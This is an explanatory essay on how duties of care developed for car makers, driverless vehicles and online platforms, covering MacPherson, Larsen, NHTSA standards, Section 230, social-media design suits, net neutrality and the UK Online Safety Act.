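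He drew a general test from these cases. A manufacturer owes a duty to make a product carefully if the product is reasonably certain to endanger life and limb when negligently made, and if the manufacturer knows that people other than the buyer will use it without testing it again. The danger has to be probable, since almost anything could hurt someone if it were defective.

The Buick easily met both conditions. It could go fifty miles an hour, so a weak wheel was almost certain to injure someone. It had seats for three people, and the buyer was a dealer who meant to resell it. Cardozo noted that the dealer was the one person who would almost certainly not use the car, yet Buick's lawyers argued that the company had a duty to protect only him.

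Buick also argued that it had relied on a reputable supplier. The supplier had sold it 80,000 wheels, and no others were found to have defective wood. Cardozo held that a company selling a finished car must still run ordinary, simple tests on its parts, and that the need for caution grows with the probability of danger. He left open whether an injured user could also sue the maker of the part.

Chief Judge Willard Bartlett dissented. The car had been moving at only eight miles an hour, and he thought a bad wheel at that speed was no more dangerous than one on a horse-drawn carriage, whose maker would owe a stranger nothing. A federal appeals court had ruled for Cadillac in a very similar case the year before. Bartlett wrote that if the law of stagecoaches no longer suited cars, the legislature should change it.

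Cardozo denied that he was changing the principle and wrote that only "the things subject to the principle" had changed. Sharkey (2023), in *Dynamic Tort Law*, discusses what the legal historians Kenneth Abraham and G. Edward White call "cloaking", the habit of presenting a new decision as an application of old ones. Bartlett was probably more candid than Cardozo about how much the law was changing. But Cardozo's approach meant that injured motorists did not have to wait for a statute, and other states followed New York over the next few decades.

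### Whether a car has to be safe to crash in

*MacPherson* made manufacturers responsible for careless construction. This left a large gap, because most crashes do not involve a broken part. A car could be built exactly as its designers intended and still impale the driver when another car hit it.

Erling Larsen was driving a 1963 Chevrolet Corvair in Michigan in February 1964 when a head-on collision drove the steering mechanism into his head. The Corvair's solid steering shaft extended from 2.7 inches in front of the leading surface of the front tyres to a point directly in front of the driver. Larsen claimed that this design had made his injuries worse, not that it had caused the collision.

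General Motors replied that it only had to make cars fit for their intended use, which did not include crashing. Several courts had accepted this argument. In *Evans v. General Motors* (1966), a federal appeals court ruled that a manufacturer had no duty to build a frame that would protect people in a collision, even if it could foresee collisions. The judges thought that requiring safer cars might be desirable but was a job for the legislature.

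Gibson (1968), writing for another federal appeals court in *Larsen v. General Motors Corporation*, rejected the argument. He cited estimates that between a quarter and two-thirds of all cars would at some point be in an accident that injured or killed someone. Crashes were therefore a foreseeable part of normal car use, whatever the manufacturer intended. He also quoted a General Motors safety engineer, who had written in 1962 that two-car collisions were so common that engineers had to evaluate a car's structure for them.

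Foreseeability alone would have made the duty almost unlimited, since drivers crash in so many ways. Gibson limited it to reasonable care under "the present state of the art". Manufacturers had to avoid unreasonable risks, but they did not have to build a car that was crash-proof or that floated. They were liable only for the additional injury that the bad design had caused. General Motors objected that juries would find this hard to calculate, but Gibson did not think the difficulty justified denying the victim any compensation.

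The decision sent Larsen's case back to the trial court, so it did not establish that the Corvair's steering was negligently designed. It also did not settle the law nationally. Another federal appeals court upheld a ruling against such a duty in 1973, while Maryland's highest court recognised one in 1974 and Florida's did so in 1976. For some years, a driver's right to sue over a dangerous dashboard or steering column depended on the state.

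### Why Congress wrote new rules

By the time of *Larsen*, Congress had acted. Gibson's opinion cites National Safety Council figures of 49,000 road deaths in 1965 and 52,500 in 1966. Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965) had attacked the Corvair and federal inaction, causing an uproar in the industry, according to ABC 17 News. General Motors hired private detectives to investigate Nader, and its president apologised at a Senate hearing. The scandal helped get the law passed, as a scandal had with the electricity holding companies.

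The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 required the government to issue safety standards for new vehicles. A new agency, now called the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), does this work. The Act covered both the risk of accidents and the risk of death or injury when they happened. Congress had therefore included crash protection in the law two years before *Larsen*, while *Evans* was still a leading case.

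A federal standard has several advantages over a lawsuit. It applies to every new car before anyone gets hurt. It can specify the test result engineers must achieve, whereas a jury may decide only that one design was unreasonable. It is also the same in every state, while two juries can reach opposite conclusions about the same design. And a manufacturer that adds an expensive safety feature to meet the standard knows that its competitors have to add one too.

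The Act is a fairly light form of prior control. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles comply and do not need NHTSA's approval for each model before selling it. Congress also kept the old duty by providing that complying with a federal standard "does not exempt any person from any liability under common law". Gibson relied on this clause when General Motors argued that safety design should be left to the new agency. He described the standards as a minimum that negligence law could add to.

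### What happened to road deaths

Federal figures put the traffic death rate in 1966 at about 5.5 per 100 million vehicle miles. NHTSA's *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate by Sub-Categories* (2026) gives an estimate of 1.10 for 2025, a drop of about 80 percent.

The comparison does not show how much of this the Act caused. The rate had been above 20 in the early 1920s, so it had already fallen by more than 70 percent without any federal safety standards. But it stopped falling in the early 1960s and was somewhat higher in 1966 than in 1961.

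A better estimate comes from studying individual safety devices. *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS for Passenger Cars* (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024), a study for NHTSA, used earlier evaluations of how well each device had worked in real crashes to estimate how many more people would have died each year without the devices. The estimate rose from 812 in 1968, when few cars had them, to about 40,000 in 2019, and totaled more than 860,000 over the whole period.

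Manufacturers would have fitted some of this equipment anyway, so Simons and colleagues divided the total lives saved between voluntary installation and the standards. For each standard, they took the share of new vehicles that already had the equipment in roughly the model year when NHTSA proposed the rule. They counted this share as voluntary from then on and credited any later increase to the standard. If 30 percent of cars had a device then and all had it two years later, they would credit the standard with the other 70 percent. By this method, they attributed 552,174 lives saved, or 64 percent of the total, to the standards. NHTSA's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives*, the press release for the research, credits the standards with all 860,000.

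Even 64 percent may be too high. The method assumes that voluntary installation would have stopped growing on the day the rule was proposed, which seems unlikely for popular equipment. Electronic stability control, which helps drivers avoid skids, went from 17 percent of new light trucks in 2004 to 49 percent in 2007, years before it became compulsory on all of them in the 2012 model year. Car buyers also put pressure on manufacturers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety attributes improvements in vehicle safety to consumer ratings as well as federal standards, and began its own crash tests in 1995 to encourage designs that went beyond the standards. But the figure could also be too low, because some manufacturers may have installed equipment early to head off a rule they expected.

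Seat belts are an awkward case because the lives they saved depended on a duty for manufacturers and another for the people in the car. Federal rules required belts in new cars from 1968, but fewer than 15 percent of people wore them in 1983. New York became the first state to require their use in 1984, other states followed, and by 2007 more than 80 percent of people wore them. ISHN's *Researcher says auto safety measures prevented millions of deaths* also attributes falling deaths to tougher drink-driving laws and restrictions on teenage drivers.

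The economist Sam Peltzman raised a more basic objection in 1975. He argued that people in safer cars drove less carefully, and that this had cancelled out the benefits of the early standards, partly by killing more pedestrians. Later researchers have mostly found a much smaller effect. But estimates based on how well a device works in a crash could miss a change in how people drive.

NHTSA has acknowledged, in a statement that Christopher Jensen quotes, that no database could produce an exact count of lives saved. The standards very probably saved hundreds of thousands of people, but the evidence does not support a figure nearly as precise as 552,174.

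### From standards to recalls

A new regime can also weaken after a strong start. In *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990), Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst found that NHTSA began by writing standards but by the mid-1970s had largely retreated from this and turned to recalls. In a recall, a manufacturer must notify owners of a defect and, since a 1974 amendment, repair it for free.

Mashaw and Harfst attributed much of this to the courts. Manufacturers could challenge a standard before it took effect, and judges examined the agency's evidence closely. In 1972 a federal appeals court agreed that NHTSA could require airbags or other automatic protection, but blocked the rule because the agency had not specified the crash-test dummy precisely enough. In 1978 another court threw out much of a standard for truck brakes, partly over doubts about the new equipment's reliability in use.

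Judges were much more accommodating about recalls. In a 1975 case that also involved broken wheels, a federal appeals court held that the government could prove a defect in General Motors trucks by showing a significant number of failures, without identifying the engineering cause. Failures in overloaded trucks still counted if the manufacturer could have foreseen the overloading.

Mashaw and Harfst thought recalls suited how American law usually works. A recall deals with a particular product that has already gone wrong, much as a lawsuit does, while a standard requires officials to predict what will work in millions of future cars. But they saw little evidence that recalls did much for safety. Many owners never bring their cars in, and a recall cannot correct a weakness that every manufacturer's cars share.

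The cost estimates from Simons and colleagues fit this account of the 1970s and 1980s. They cover the equipment that federal standards added to an average new car, in 2019 dollars, and allow for manufacturers getting better at making that equipment.

| Model year | Cost per car due to federal standards |
|---|---|
| 1968 | $94 |
| 1976 | $327 |
| 1985 | $301 |
| 1990 | $559 |
| 2019 | $1,604 |

The nine years without an increase suggest that NHTSA added few substantial requirements for cars in that period. The later figures show that the retreat was temporary. The courts helped the recovery when the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that the Reagan administration could not scrap the requirement for automatic protection without a proper explanation. NHTSA had first proposed such a requirement in 1969. Airbags did not become compulsory in all new cars until the late 1990s, after Congress ordered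 it.

Recalls have had their own problems. The Transportation Department's inspector general found weaknesses in NHTSA's defect investigations in 2015 and again in 2018. The largest recall in American history involved Takata airbags, whose inflators could explode and spray metal at drivers and passengers. Many manufacturers used these airbags, so one supplier's mistake affected much of the industry.

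### When a federal standard blocks a lawsuit

Congress had said that complying with a standard was no defence to a common-law claim, but the Act also stopped states from setting their own conflicting safety standards. A jury verdict can have much the same effect as a state standard, because a manufacturer that loses one case will probably change its design. The Supreme Court had to decide how far the Act preempted common-law claims.

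Alexis Geier crashed a 1987 Honda that had seat belts but no airbag. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), she argued that leaving out the airbag was negligent. The federal standard for that year required automatic protection in only some new cars and let manufacturers choose between airbags and other devices, such as self-fastening belts. The Court ruled against her five to four.

Justice Breyer explained that the clause preserving common-law liability allowed most lawsuits, but not one that conflicted with the purpose of a federal standard. The Transportation Department had wanted a mixture of devices, introduced gradually, to compare them and avoid a public backlash against airbags. A duty to put airbags in every car would have defeated that plan.

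*Williamson v. Mazda* (2011) looked similar, but the Court reached the opposite result. Thanh Williamson died in a crash while wearing a lap belt in an inner rear seat of a Mazda minivan. The standard let manufacturers install either a lap belt or a lap-and-shoulder belt there. Her family argued that Mazda should have installed the lap-and-shoulder belt, and the Court unanimously allowed the claim.

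The difference was the government's reason for offering a choice. Officials had left shoulder belts optional in those seats mainly because they doubted the benefits would justify the cost, and they had no particular wish to see lap belts on the road. Breyer noted that nearly every standard leaves manufacturers some options, and that if this were enough for preemption, the clause preserving common-law claims would mean very little.

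So a federal standard is normally a minimum, and it blocks a claim only if the claim's success would undermine one of the regulator's goals. This compromise is sensible but hard to apply in advance. Manufacturers and victims may have to search old rulemaking documents to learn why an agency allowed a choice, then wait years for a court to confirm their reading.

### How the old duty and the new regime compare

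The old duty's greatest weakness was its reach. Courts took seventy-four years to move from *Winterbottom* to *MacPherson*, and another fifty-two to get to *Larsen*. Congress made manufacturers responsible for crash protection in a single statute. But the standards under that statute also left a gap, because they concentrated on people inside the vehicle. The Congressional Research Service's *Motor Vehicle Safety* (2020) links an increase in pedestrian and cyclist deaths to the growing number of SUVs. Several other countries required new vehicles to have systems that reduce harm to pedestrians, while the United States did not.

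The two approaches partly made up for each other's weaknesses in stringency. The duty of care rises with the state of the art, as it did for electric companies, while federal standards for cars barely changed for almost a decade. During that time, a jury could in principle require more than those standards, except where a claim conflicted with a federal purpose. Enforcing the old duty required a victim willing to sue a large company, and Larsen was still arguing about whether he could have a trial four years after his crash. NHTSA could act for everyone at once, but how well it did so depended on its investigators and the courts.

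Simons and colleagues estimate that the average 2019 car contained $2,428 of safety equipment beyond what was standard in 1965, including what manufacturers had added voluntarily. From 1968 to 2019, the equipment added because of the standards cost $586 billion, counting the extra fuel needed to carry it, and produced $2.27 trillion in economic benefits such as lower medical bills and less lost work. These benefits exclude any value of life beyond what people earn and produce. Even if the true benefits were half what the agency's researchers estimated, they would still be almost twice the cost.

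### Cars without drivers

Driverless cars again raise the question of who owes the duty, because the person whom road law has always held responsible may be asleep in the back seat or absent. Traffic offences, licensing, much of accident law and many vehicle standards assume a human driver. NHTSA's *2019 Safety Advancements* described a request for public comment on removing requirements that hindered automated vehicles.

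Britain passed a new statute, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, under which a vehicle needs government authorisation before it can legally drive itself. Every authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", typically the manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible for how it drives. While the system is in control, the person in the driver's seat cannot be prosecuted for the way the car drives, but still has other duties, such as making sure it is insured. The government can fine the company, suspend the authorisation or send inspectors to investigate an incident.

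The new regime takes its safety standard from existing road law. The Act's safety principles must aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", which is close to the test that British courts already use for careless driving. A 2018 statute uses existing insurance to compensate victims. When an automated car causes a crash while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. Much of the 2024 Act depends on detailed regulations, and in 2025 the government said it expected to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027.

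The United States had no comparable federal statute at the end of 2025. States decided whether driverless cars could use their roads, while NHTSA regulated the vehicles, required companies to report certain crashes and used its recall powers. Recalls may work better for driverless cars than for the cars Mashaw and Harfst wrote about, since a company can often correct its software remotely without waiting for owners to visit a garage. In December 2025 Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, issued a software recall after some of its cars had driven past stopped school buses.

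Injured people mostly have to rely on ordinary negligence and products liability. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami held Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal crash and awarded about $243 million against the company. It assigned the other two-thirds to the driver, who had been using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, and looking for a dropped phone. Apportioning blame this way requires expert evidence about software that only the manufacturer fully understands. Gifford predicted in 2018 that liability for autonomous vehicles would come to resemble workers' compensation, and victims would no longer have to prove which party was at fault. Under Britain's insurance rule, victims already avoid much of the work of proving fault.

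American traffic law has also had to adapt in smaller ways. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo taxi for an illegal U-turn but could not write a ticket because there was no driver to give it to. A California statute, effective July 2026, lets officers issue a notice to the manufacturer instead. The notice is not a fine, but it goes to the company that can change how the car drives.

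## Should an old duty be lifted? The internet

With cars, American courts and legislatures gradually put more responsibility on the companies that could prevent the harm. With online services, Congress did the opposite. In 1996 it removed most of their responsibility for what users post, soon after a court had applied the old law of defamation to one service with a perverse result.

Congress had a good reason to create the exemption, but judges read it as covering much more than the problem that prompted it, and it stayed in force while the services it covered changed enormously. Two comparisons help in judging it. An American agency tried to extend an old duty to broadband without help from Congress, and the British Parliament drew on an old duty to write new rules for online services.

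### Publishers, distributors and bulletin boards

Defamation law, which lets people sue over false statements that damage their reputations, had long imposed different duties on publishers and distributors. A publisher, such as a newspaper, was liable for a libel in a reader's letter as though it had written the letter itself. A distributor, such as a bookshop or library, was liable only if it knew or had reason to know that it was passing on a libel. This distinction made sense for print because newspaper editors read what they publish, while a bookseller who had to check every book would stock very few.

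A federal court in New York applied the distinction to an online service in *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991). CompuServe's subscribers could read a newsletter called Rumorville, which had allegedly defamed a competitor. An outside firm managed the forum that carried the newsletter, and CompuServe had no chance to review an issue before it went online. The judge compared CompuServe to a public library, a bookshop or a newsstand, in a passage reproduced by Internet Library. The claim failed because the competitor had no evidence that CompuServe knew or should have known about the statements.

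Ain (1995), in *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy*, reached the opposite result for a service that did more to control what its users posted. Prodigy advertised itself as suitable for families. It had content guidelines, software that screened messages for offensive language, and "Board Leaders" who could delete messages. A user of its Money Talk board accused Stratton Oakmont, a brokerage firm, of fraud and called it a "cult of brokers who either lie for a living or get fired". Prodigy said its staff could not manually review all of the 60,000 messages that users posted each day. Ain, a New York trial judge, agreed that bulletin boards should generally have the same duty as bookshops, but he ruled that Prodigy had made itself a publisher by choosing to control what appeared.

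He anticipated the objection that other services would stop moderating, and answered that customers who wanted a cleaner service might pay enough to cover the added risk. That might have worked if Prodigy had been liable only for moderating carelessly. But because it had tried to keep some messages clean, it could be sued over a libel in any of those 60,000 daily messages. An online service could therefore reduce its liability by taking less care, whereas electric companies had to take more care as the danger grew.

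The case also shows that a publisher worried about liability might delete a message that turns out to be right. One of the messages predicted that Daniel Porush, Stratton Oakmont's president, would soon be a proven criminal, and in 1999 he pleaded guilty to securities fraud. The firm dropped its $200 million suit in October 1995 and agreed not to oppose Prodigy's request to overturn the ruling, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press's *Broker drops suit against Prodigy over anonymous statements* (1995). The court let the ruling stand anyway.

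### Section 230

Congress was already working on a response. Representatives Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden wrote what became Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. The Act was mainly intended to keep indecent material away from children.

Section 230 has two main parts. The first bars anyone from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. The second protects a service from liability for restricting, in good faith, material it considers obscene, violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable". Neither part blocks federal criminal prosecutions or intellectual property claims. A service also remains responsible for material it helped to create or develop, which may matter a great deal for chatbots.

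The statute clearly reversed *Stratton Oakmont*, but it was less clear whether a service still had the distributor's duty once it knew about a libel. A court answered that question in a case with unusually ugly facts.

Six days after the Oklahoma City bombing of April 1995, someone advertised on an America Online (AOL) bulletin board T-shirts with tasteless slogans about the attack and told buyers to call Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with it. Zeran phoned AOL repeatedly, but new advertisements kept appearing. By the end of the month he was getting an abusive call about every two minutes. He could not change his number because he ran a business from home.

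Zeran argued that AOL was at least a distributor, and that it had known about the hoax since his first call. Writing for a federal appeals court in *Zeran v. America Online*, Wilkinson (1997) rejected this argument. He classed distributors as one kind of publisher, so the statute protected them too. He also thought that liability after a complaint would defeat Congress's purposes. A service would have to investigate every complaint and quickly make a legal judgement. Since it could be liable for leaving a message up but not for removing it, it would tend to remove whatever anyone complained about. And a service that went looking for harmful material would learn of more of it and so face more lawsuits.

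These arguments are strong for complaints in general, but they fit Zeran's complaint badly. AOL did not need a difficult investigation to establish that Zeran was not selling bombing souvenirs. Wilkinson pointed out that whoever posted the messages was still liable, but nobody had identified that person.

FindLaw's *Zeran v. AOL* argues that Wilkinson went well beyond the text and history of a provision meant to encourage screening. Justice Clarence Thomas made a similar argument in 2020. American judges have mostly disagreed. Carome, Jain and Coleman wrote in *Fourth Circuit Augments Protections* (2010) that courts across the country had consistently followed *Zeran*, though their law firm had represented AOL and was not neutral.

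Congress could have reversed *Stratton Oakmont* and kept the duty from *Cubby*. The courts might even have corrected the mistake themselves. In 1999 New York's highest court ruled, in another case against Prodigy, that excluding some vulgar messages did not make the company the publisher of the rest. The court relied on ordinary defamation law, not Section 230. But its ruling came four years after *Stratton Oakmont* and settled the law only in New York.

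Britain kept a duty based on care and knowledge. Its Defamation Act 1996 gave a defence to anyone who was not the author, editor or publisher, had taken reasonable care, and had no reason to believe they were helping to publish a libel. In *Godfrey v Demon* (1999), an internet provider lost this defence because it left a forged message on its server after the victim asked the company to remove it.

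Wilkinson's prediction came partly true in Britain. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, found in 2002 that providers were often safest removing material after a complaint, even if it might be true. In 2013 Parliament gave website operators a defence when the claimant can identify the person who posted the statement. Operators can usually keep the defence for anonymous posts by following a set procedure after a complaint. A rule like that would have given Zeran some help without making AOL judge every dispute between people who used their own names.

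### What the immunity made possible

The case for Section 230 rests on the number of messages that services host. If users post millions, a service will face many legal threats even if only a very small proportion of messages provoke one, and defending against a weak claim is expensive unless a judge can dismiss it early. EFF, an American digital rights group, argues that services facing those costs will remove lawful speech after spurious threats, filter it in advance or stop hosting it. Small services are especially vulnerable because they can't afford the lawyers and moderators that a company like Meta employs. The statute also let services compete by moderating differently. A children's site, for example, could delete swearing without becoming liable for everything it missed.

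In *How Law Made Silicon Valley* (2014), the legal scholar Anupam Chander argued that liability rules such as Section 230 helped American web companies pull ahead of rivals in Europe and Asia. The timing fits, but the United States also had more venture capital and a huge market with one main language. From 2000, European Union law protected companies hosting users' material only until they learned it was illegal. Europeans still got forums, reviews and social networks, many of them from American companies that had to obey the European rule there. A duty based on knowledge would probably have made American services more cautious and perhaps slower to grow, without preventing them.

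### After the bulletin boards

In 1996 a bulletin board usually stored messages and showed them, in order, to anyone who opened it. Social media companies now choose what each user sees by predicting what will keep them watching. Part of the case for immunity was that a service could not examine everything it carried. That argument is harder to accept from a company whose software analyses every post to decide who should see it.

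The case still has some force despite the change. Software that predicts whether a user will enjoy a restaurant review cannot determine whether the review is true. And a service that carries more posts than anyone could read has to rank them somehow.

Most courts initially treated ranking as part of publishing. In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), families of people killed or injured in Hamas attacks argued that Facebook's algorithms had directed Hamas's posts to people likely to sympathise with them. A federal appeals court ruled that arranging and displaying other people's material was what publishers had always done. One judge partly dissented, mainly over the algorithms that suggested new friends and groups. In 2023 the Supreme Court decided a similar case against Google without addressing Section 230.

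The immunity also continued to cover cases like Zeran's. Matthew Herrick's former boyfriend set up fake profiles of him on Grindr, a dating app, and sent more than a thousand men to his home and workplace for sex. Herrick said Grindr had ignored dozens of complaints. In 2019, a court ruled that Section 230 barred most of his claims, including his claim that the app was defectively designed.

Congress has significantly narrowed the immunity only once, with a 2018 exception for sex trafficking. CSIS's *Four Lessons from Historical Tech Regulation to Aid AI Policymaking*, a 2023 commentary from a Washington research institute, explains part of the difficulty. Democrats tended to want changes that would lead companies to remove more material, while Republicans wanted companies to remove less. Both parties disliked the law, but neither had a majority for a particular replacement.

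### Suing over the design

Lawyers for injured people found another way to sue, relying on the duty to design a reasonably safe product, which courts had by then applied to cars for decades.

*Lemmon v. Snap* (2021) arose from a Wisconsin car crash that killed three young men after their car had reached 123 miles an hour. Shortly before the crash, one of them opened Snapchat's "speed filter", which displayed how fast the user was moving. The parents of two of the men alleged that many users believed the app would reward them for recording a speed above 100 miles an hour, and that Snap knew this. A federal appeals court allowed the claim to proceed because it treated Snap as the maker of a product and did not depend on whether the men had ever sent a picture. Snap could have removed the filter without changing or deleting anything its users posted.

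*Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) went further. Ten-year-old Nylah Anderson died after trying a "blackout challenge," in which people choked themselves until they passed out. She had seen it in a video that another user made and TikTok's algorithm recommended to her. A few weeks before the *Anderson* decision, the Supreme Court had written that a platform's selection of other people's speech could be the platform's own expression, which the First Amendment protects. A federal appeals court in Philadelphia reasoned that the recommendation was therefore TikTok's own speech, and that Section 230 did not protect it because the law covers only information from someone else.

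The argument is ingenious, but if recommendations are a company's own speech, the company can claim constitutional protection for them. The appeals court that decided *Zeran* also reached a different conclusion in 2025, holding that Section 230 barred a claim over racist material that Facebook's algorithm had shown to a mass murderer.

Claims about addiction followed, mostly on behalf of children. By August 2026 there were about 2,400 in federal court and 3,300 in a combined proceeding in California's courts, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Allows Thousands of Social Media Suits Over User Addiction Claims* (2026). Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the judge in charge of the federal cases, had ruled on each alleged defect separately in 2023. She let the plaintiffs sue over weak age checks, poor parental controls and obstacles to closing an account, since companies could fix these without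 interfering with what users posted. She did not let them sue over the design of the recommendation algorithms, the endless feeds or the lack of default time limits, because changing those would mean publishing less or publishing differently. But plaintiffs could still argue that the companies should have warned people about the risks.

Her distinction is reasonable but hard to maintain. Automatic play is a design feature, but a feed can only be addictive if it has content. Law360's *Massachusetts High Court Rejects Section 230 Defense In Instagram Addiction Suit* (2026) reported that in April 2026 the state's highest court let Massachusetts sue over Instagram's design because the alleged harm came from how the platform worked.

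Two juries had found against Meta by then. In New Mexico, jurors found in March that the company had broken the state's consumer protection law and ordered it to pay $375 million. A judge added $567 million in August for a youth mental health fund, bringing the total to almost $950 million, according to Stanciuc's *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered* (2026). The day after the New Mexico verdict, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent towards a 20-year-old woman who had used Instagram and YouTube compulsively since childhood. It awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta responsible for 70 percent, as Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) reported. Her lawyers had focused on features such as autoplay. The trial judge refused a new trial, and both companies had appealed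 by mid-July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

Meta also tried to stop the federal cases before trial. In the Ninth Circuit's *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), Judge Jacqueline Nguyen held that Section 230 is a defence to liability, not an immunity from being sued, so Meta had to wait for a final judgment before appealing. The decision did not settle whether Section 230 covers design. But a company that thinks the statute protects it may now have to pay for years of document requests and a public trial before an appeals court agrees, which is why EFF objected.

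Sixteen days later, early in a trial brought by four states, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026) reported that the deal settled claims by 47 states and that Meta's revenue in 2025 was $201 billion. Meta will pay over ten years, so each year's share is less than 1 percent of that revenue. The judge approved the agreement, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

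The changes to the apps may matter more than the money. Ruwitch (2026), in *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial*, lists a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18, a block between midnight and 6 a.m. that only a parent can lift, and an independent auditor who can report to the states. Gonzalez Rogers had excluded default time limits, among other features, from the injury claims, so the states negotiated a term that a court might not have been able to order on a design claim. The settlement is in effect a small set of rules written for one company, and Meta promptly urged its competitors to accept the same terms.

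Settlements have also delayed a ruling on whether Section 230 covers design. Meta settled during jury selection for the second Los Angeles trial, according to Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*. Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial* reported that Snap, the last defendant, settled in early November. That left the appeals from the March verdicts as the most likely way to get a ruling. If the companies win those appeals, the old duty could shrink again, though the settlements would presumably survive.

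### Broadband and the limits of an agency

American broadband companies mostly faced the reverse problem. Nobody had lifted an old duty from them, but nobody could decide whether they had one.

Telephone companies are common carriers, which must serve everyone on reasonable terms and without unjust discrimination. Under the Telecommunications Act of 1996, that duty applies to a "telecommunications service", which carries information of the customer's choosing without changing it, but not to an "information service", which offers a way to store, process or retrieve information. Broadband companies carry data, but they also run systems that look up web addresses and store copies of popular pages, so the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had to decide how to classify broadband.

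If broadband companies had common carrier duties, the FCC could forbid them from blocking websites or slowing down competitors' videos, a policy called net neutrality. The FCC repeatedly changed its mind about whether to impose those duties.

| Year | What the FCC decided | What the courts did |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Cable broadband is an information service | The Supreme Court upheld this in 2005 |
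| 2010 | Broadband is still an information service, but companies may not block or unreasonably discriminate | An appeals court struck down the main rules in 2014 because they amounted to common carrier duties |
| 2015 | Broadband is a telecommunications service | An appeals court upheld this in 2016 |
| 2017 | Broadband is an information service | An appeals court mostly upheld this in 2019 |
| 2024 | Broadband is a telecommunications service | The Sixth Circuit set this aside in January 2025 |

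The courts could approve opposite answers because, under a doctrine called *Chevron* deference, judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. In 2005 the Supreme Court found the statute ambiguous and left the matter to the FCC. Justice Antonin Scalia dissented, comparing a cable company to a pizzeria that delivers pizzas but claims not to offer delivery. After that, the FCC's position depended largely on which party held a majority on the commission.

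In June 2024 the Supreme Court abolished *Chevron* deference and told judges to find the best reading of a statute themselves. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, then ruled that broadband was an information service because companies at least let customers retrieve information from elsewhere. Supporters of the 2024 rules decided not to appeal to the Supreme Court. The FCC cannot restore common carrier duties for broadband unless another court disagrees or Congress changes the statute.

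The old duty was flexible enough. In 2015 the FCC applied the parts it wanted, such as the ban on unreasonable discrimination, and declined to apply hundreds of telephone rules, including those on setting prices. The extension was weak because an agency had made it rather than a court. Later judges in New York had to follow *MacPherson* or explain why not, but a new majority at the FCC could reverse the previous one within two years, and after 2024 a court could rule that the agency had never had the choice.

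It is hard to say how much the changes harmed customers. After the 2017 repeal, broadband companies did not block websites on a large scale, though some campaigners had feared they would. They may not have wanted to, or they may have been wary of customers and state governments. California passed its own net neutrality law in 2018, and a federal appeals court let it stand because the FCC had given up the authority to regulate broadband this way and so could not stop a state from doing it. Economists disagree about whether common carrier status reduced investment. The reversals were expensive for anyone who had to plan a network around them.

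### Britain's statutory duty of care

From 2018, William Perrin, a former civil servant, and Lorna Woods, a law professor, developed a proposal for Carnegie UK, a charitable foundation. It would give social media companies a duty of care modelled largely on workplace safety law. Under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, an employer must protect employees "so far as is reasonably practicable". The employer must assess and reduce the workplace's risks, and an inspector can intervene before an accident. Perrin and Woods argued that an online platform is also a place a company designs and controls. A general duty to prevent harm there would not need rewriting for every new feature, just as the 1974 Act had stayed useful while workplaces changed.

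The government adopted the idea in 2019, but the Online Safety Act 2023 is a hybrid. Parliament replaced the single general duty with many specific ones, in a statute of more than 200 sections. Services must assess the risk that users will meet illegal material or that children will meet harmful material, then take proportionate steps to reduce it. Pornography sites must check users' ages. Ofcom, the communications regulator, publishes codes of practice and can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. It can also ask a court to make payment firms or internet providers cut off a service.

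The codes have changed the original idea more than the length of the Act has. A company that follows the measures in a code is treated as complying with the relevant duty. This gives smaller companies certainty, but it also allows a company to ignore a serious risk identified in its own assessment if the code contains no measure for it. Woods and others have criticised this. An employer under the 1974 Act could not rely on a checklist in the same way.

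The duties on illegal content took effect in March 2025 and those on protecting children in July. Ofcom opened dozens of investigations that year, and its early fines fell mainly on small or obscure companies:

- In October it fined 4chan, an American message board, £20,000 for not answering requests for information.
- In November it fined Itai Tech, which ran a site for making fake nude images, £50,000 for not checking users' ages.
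- In December it fined AVS Group, a pornography company, £1 million over its age checks.

4chan refused to pay and sued Ofcom in an American court, arguing that a British regulator had no authority over it. In January 2026, Ofcom opened an investigation into X, a much larger company, after people used its Grok chatbot to make sexualised images of real people.

The fines may understate the Act's effect, since the largest pornography sites introduced age checks in July 2025 without waiting to be fined. But downloads of software that disguises a user's location jumped at the same time, so some people were evidently avoiding the checks. The Act also burdened services that nobody meant to target. In December 2024, the operator of a London cycling forum announced plans to close it and about 300 other small forums because of the legal risk.

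### How the internet's rules did on the four tests

Section 230 does worst on reach, because it left responsibility with the person who posted, who is often anonymous or has no money, and lifted it from the company that could remove the post. That was defensible while companies knew little about what they carried, but it was already hard to defend for the messages that AOL knew about in 1995.

The immunity also could not adjust as services changed, since an immune company takes on no new duty when it moves from displaying messages to recommending them. Courts restored some pressure on companies by allowing claims over design, but these claims made little progress until 2021 and still depend on a disputed distinction between a product and its contents. Britain's risk assessments should adapt better, because a service must reassess its risks before making a significant change to its design.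 How much companies then have to do will depend largely on how quickly Ofcom updates its codes.

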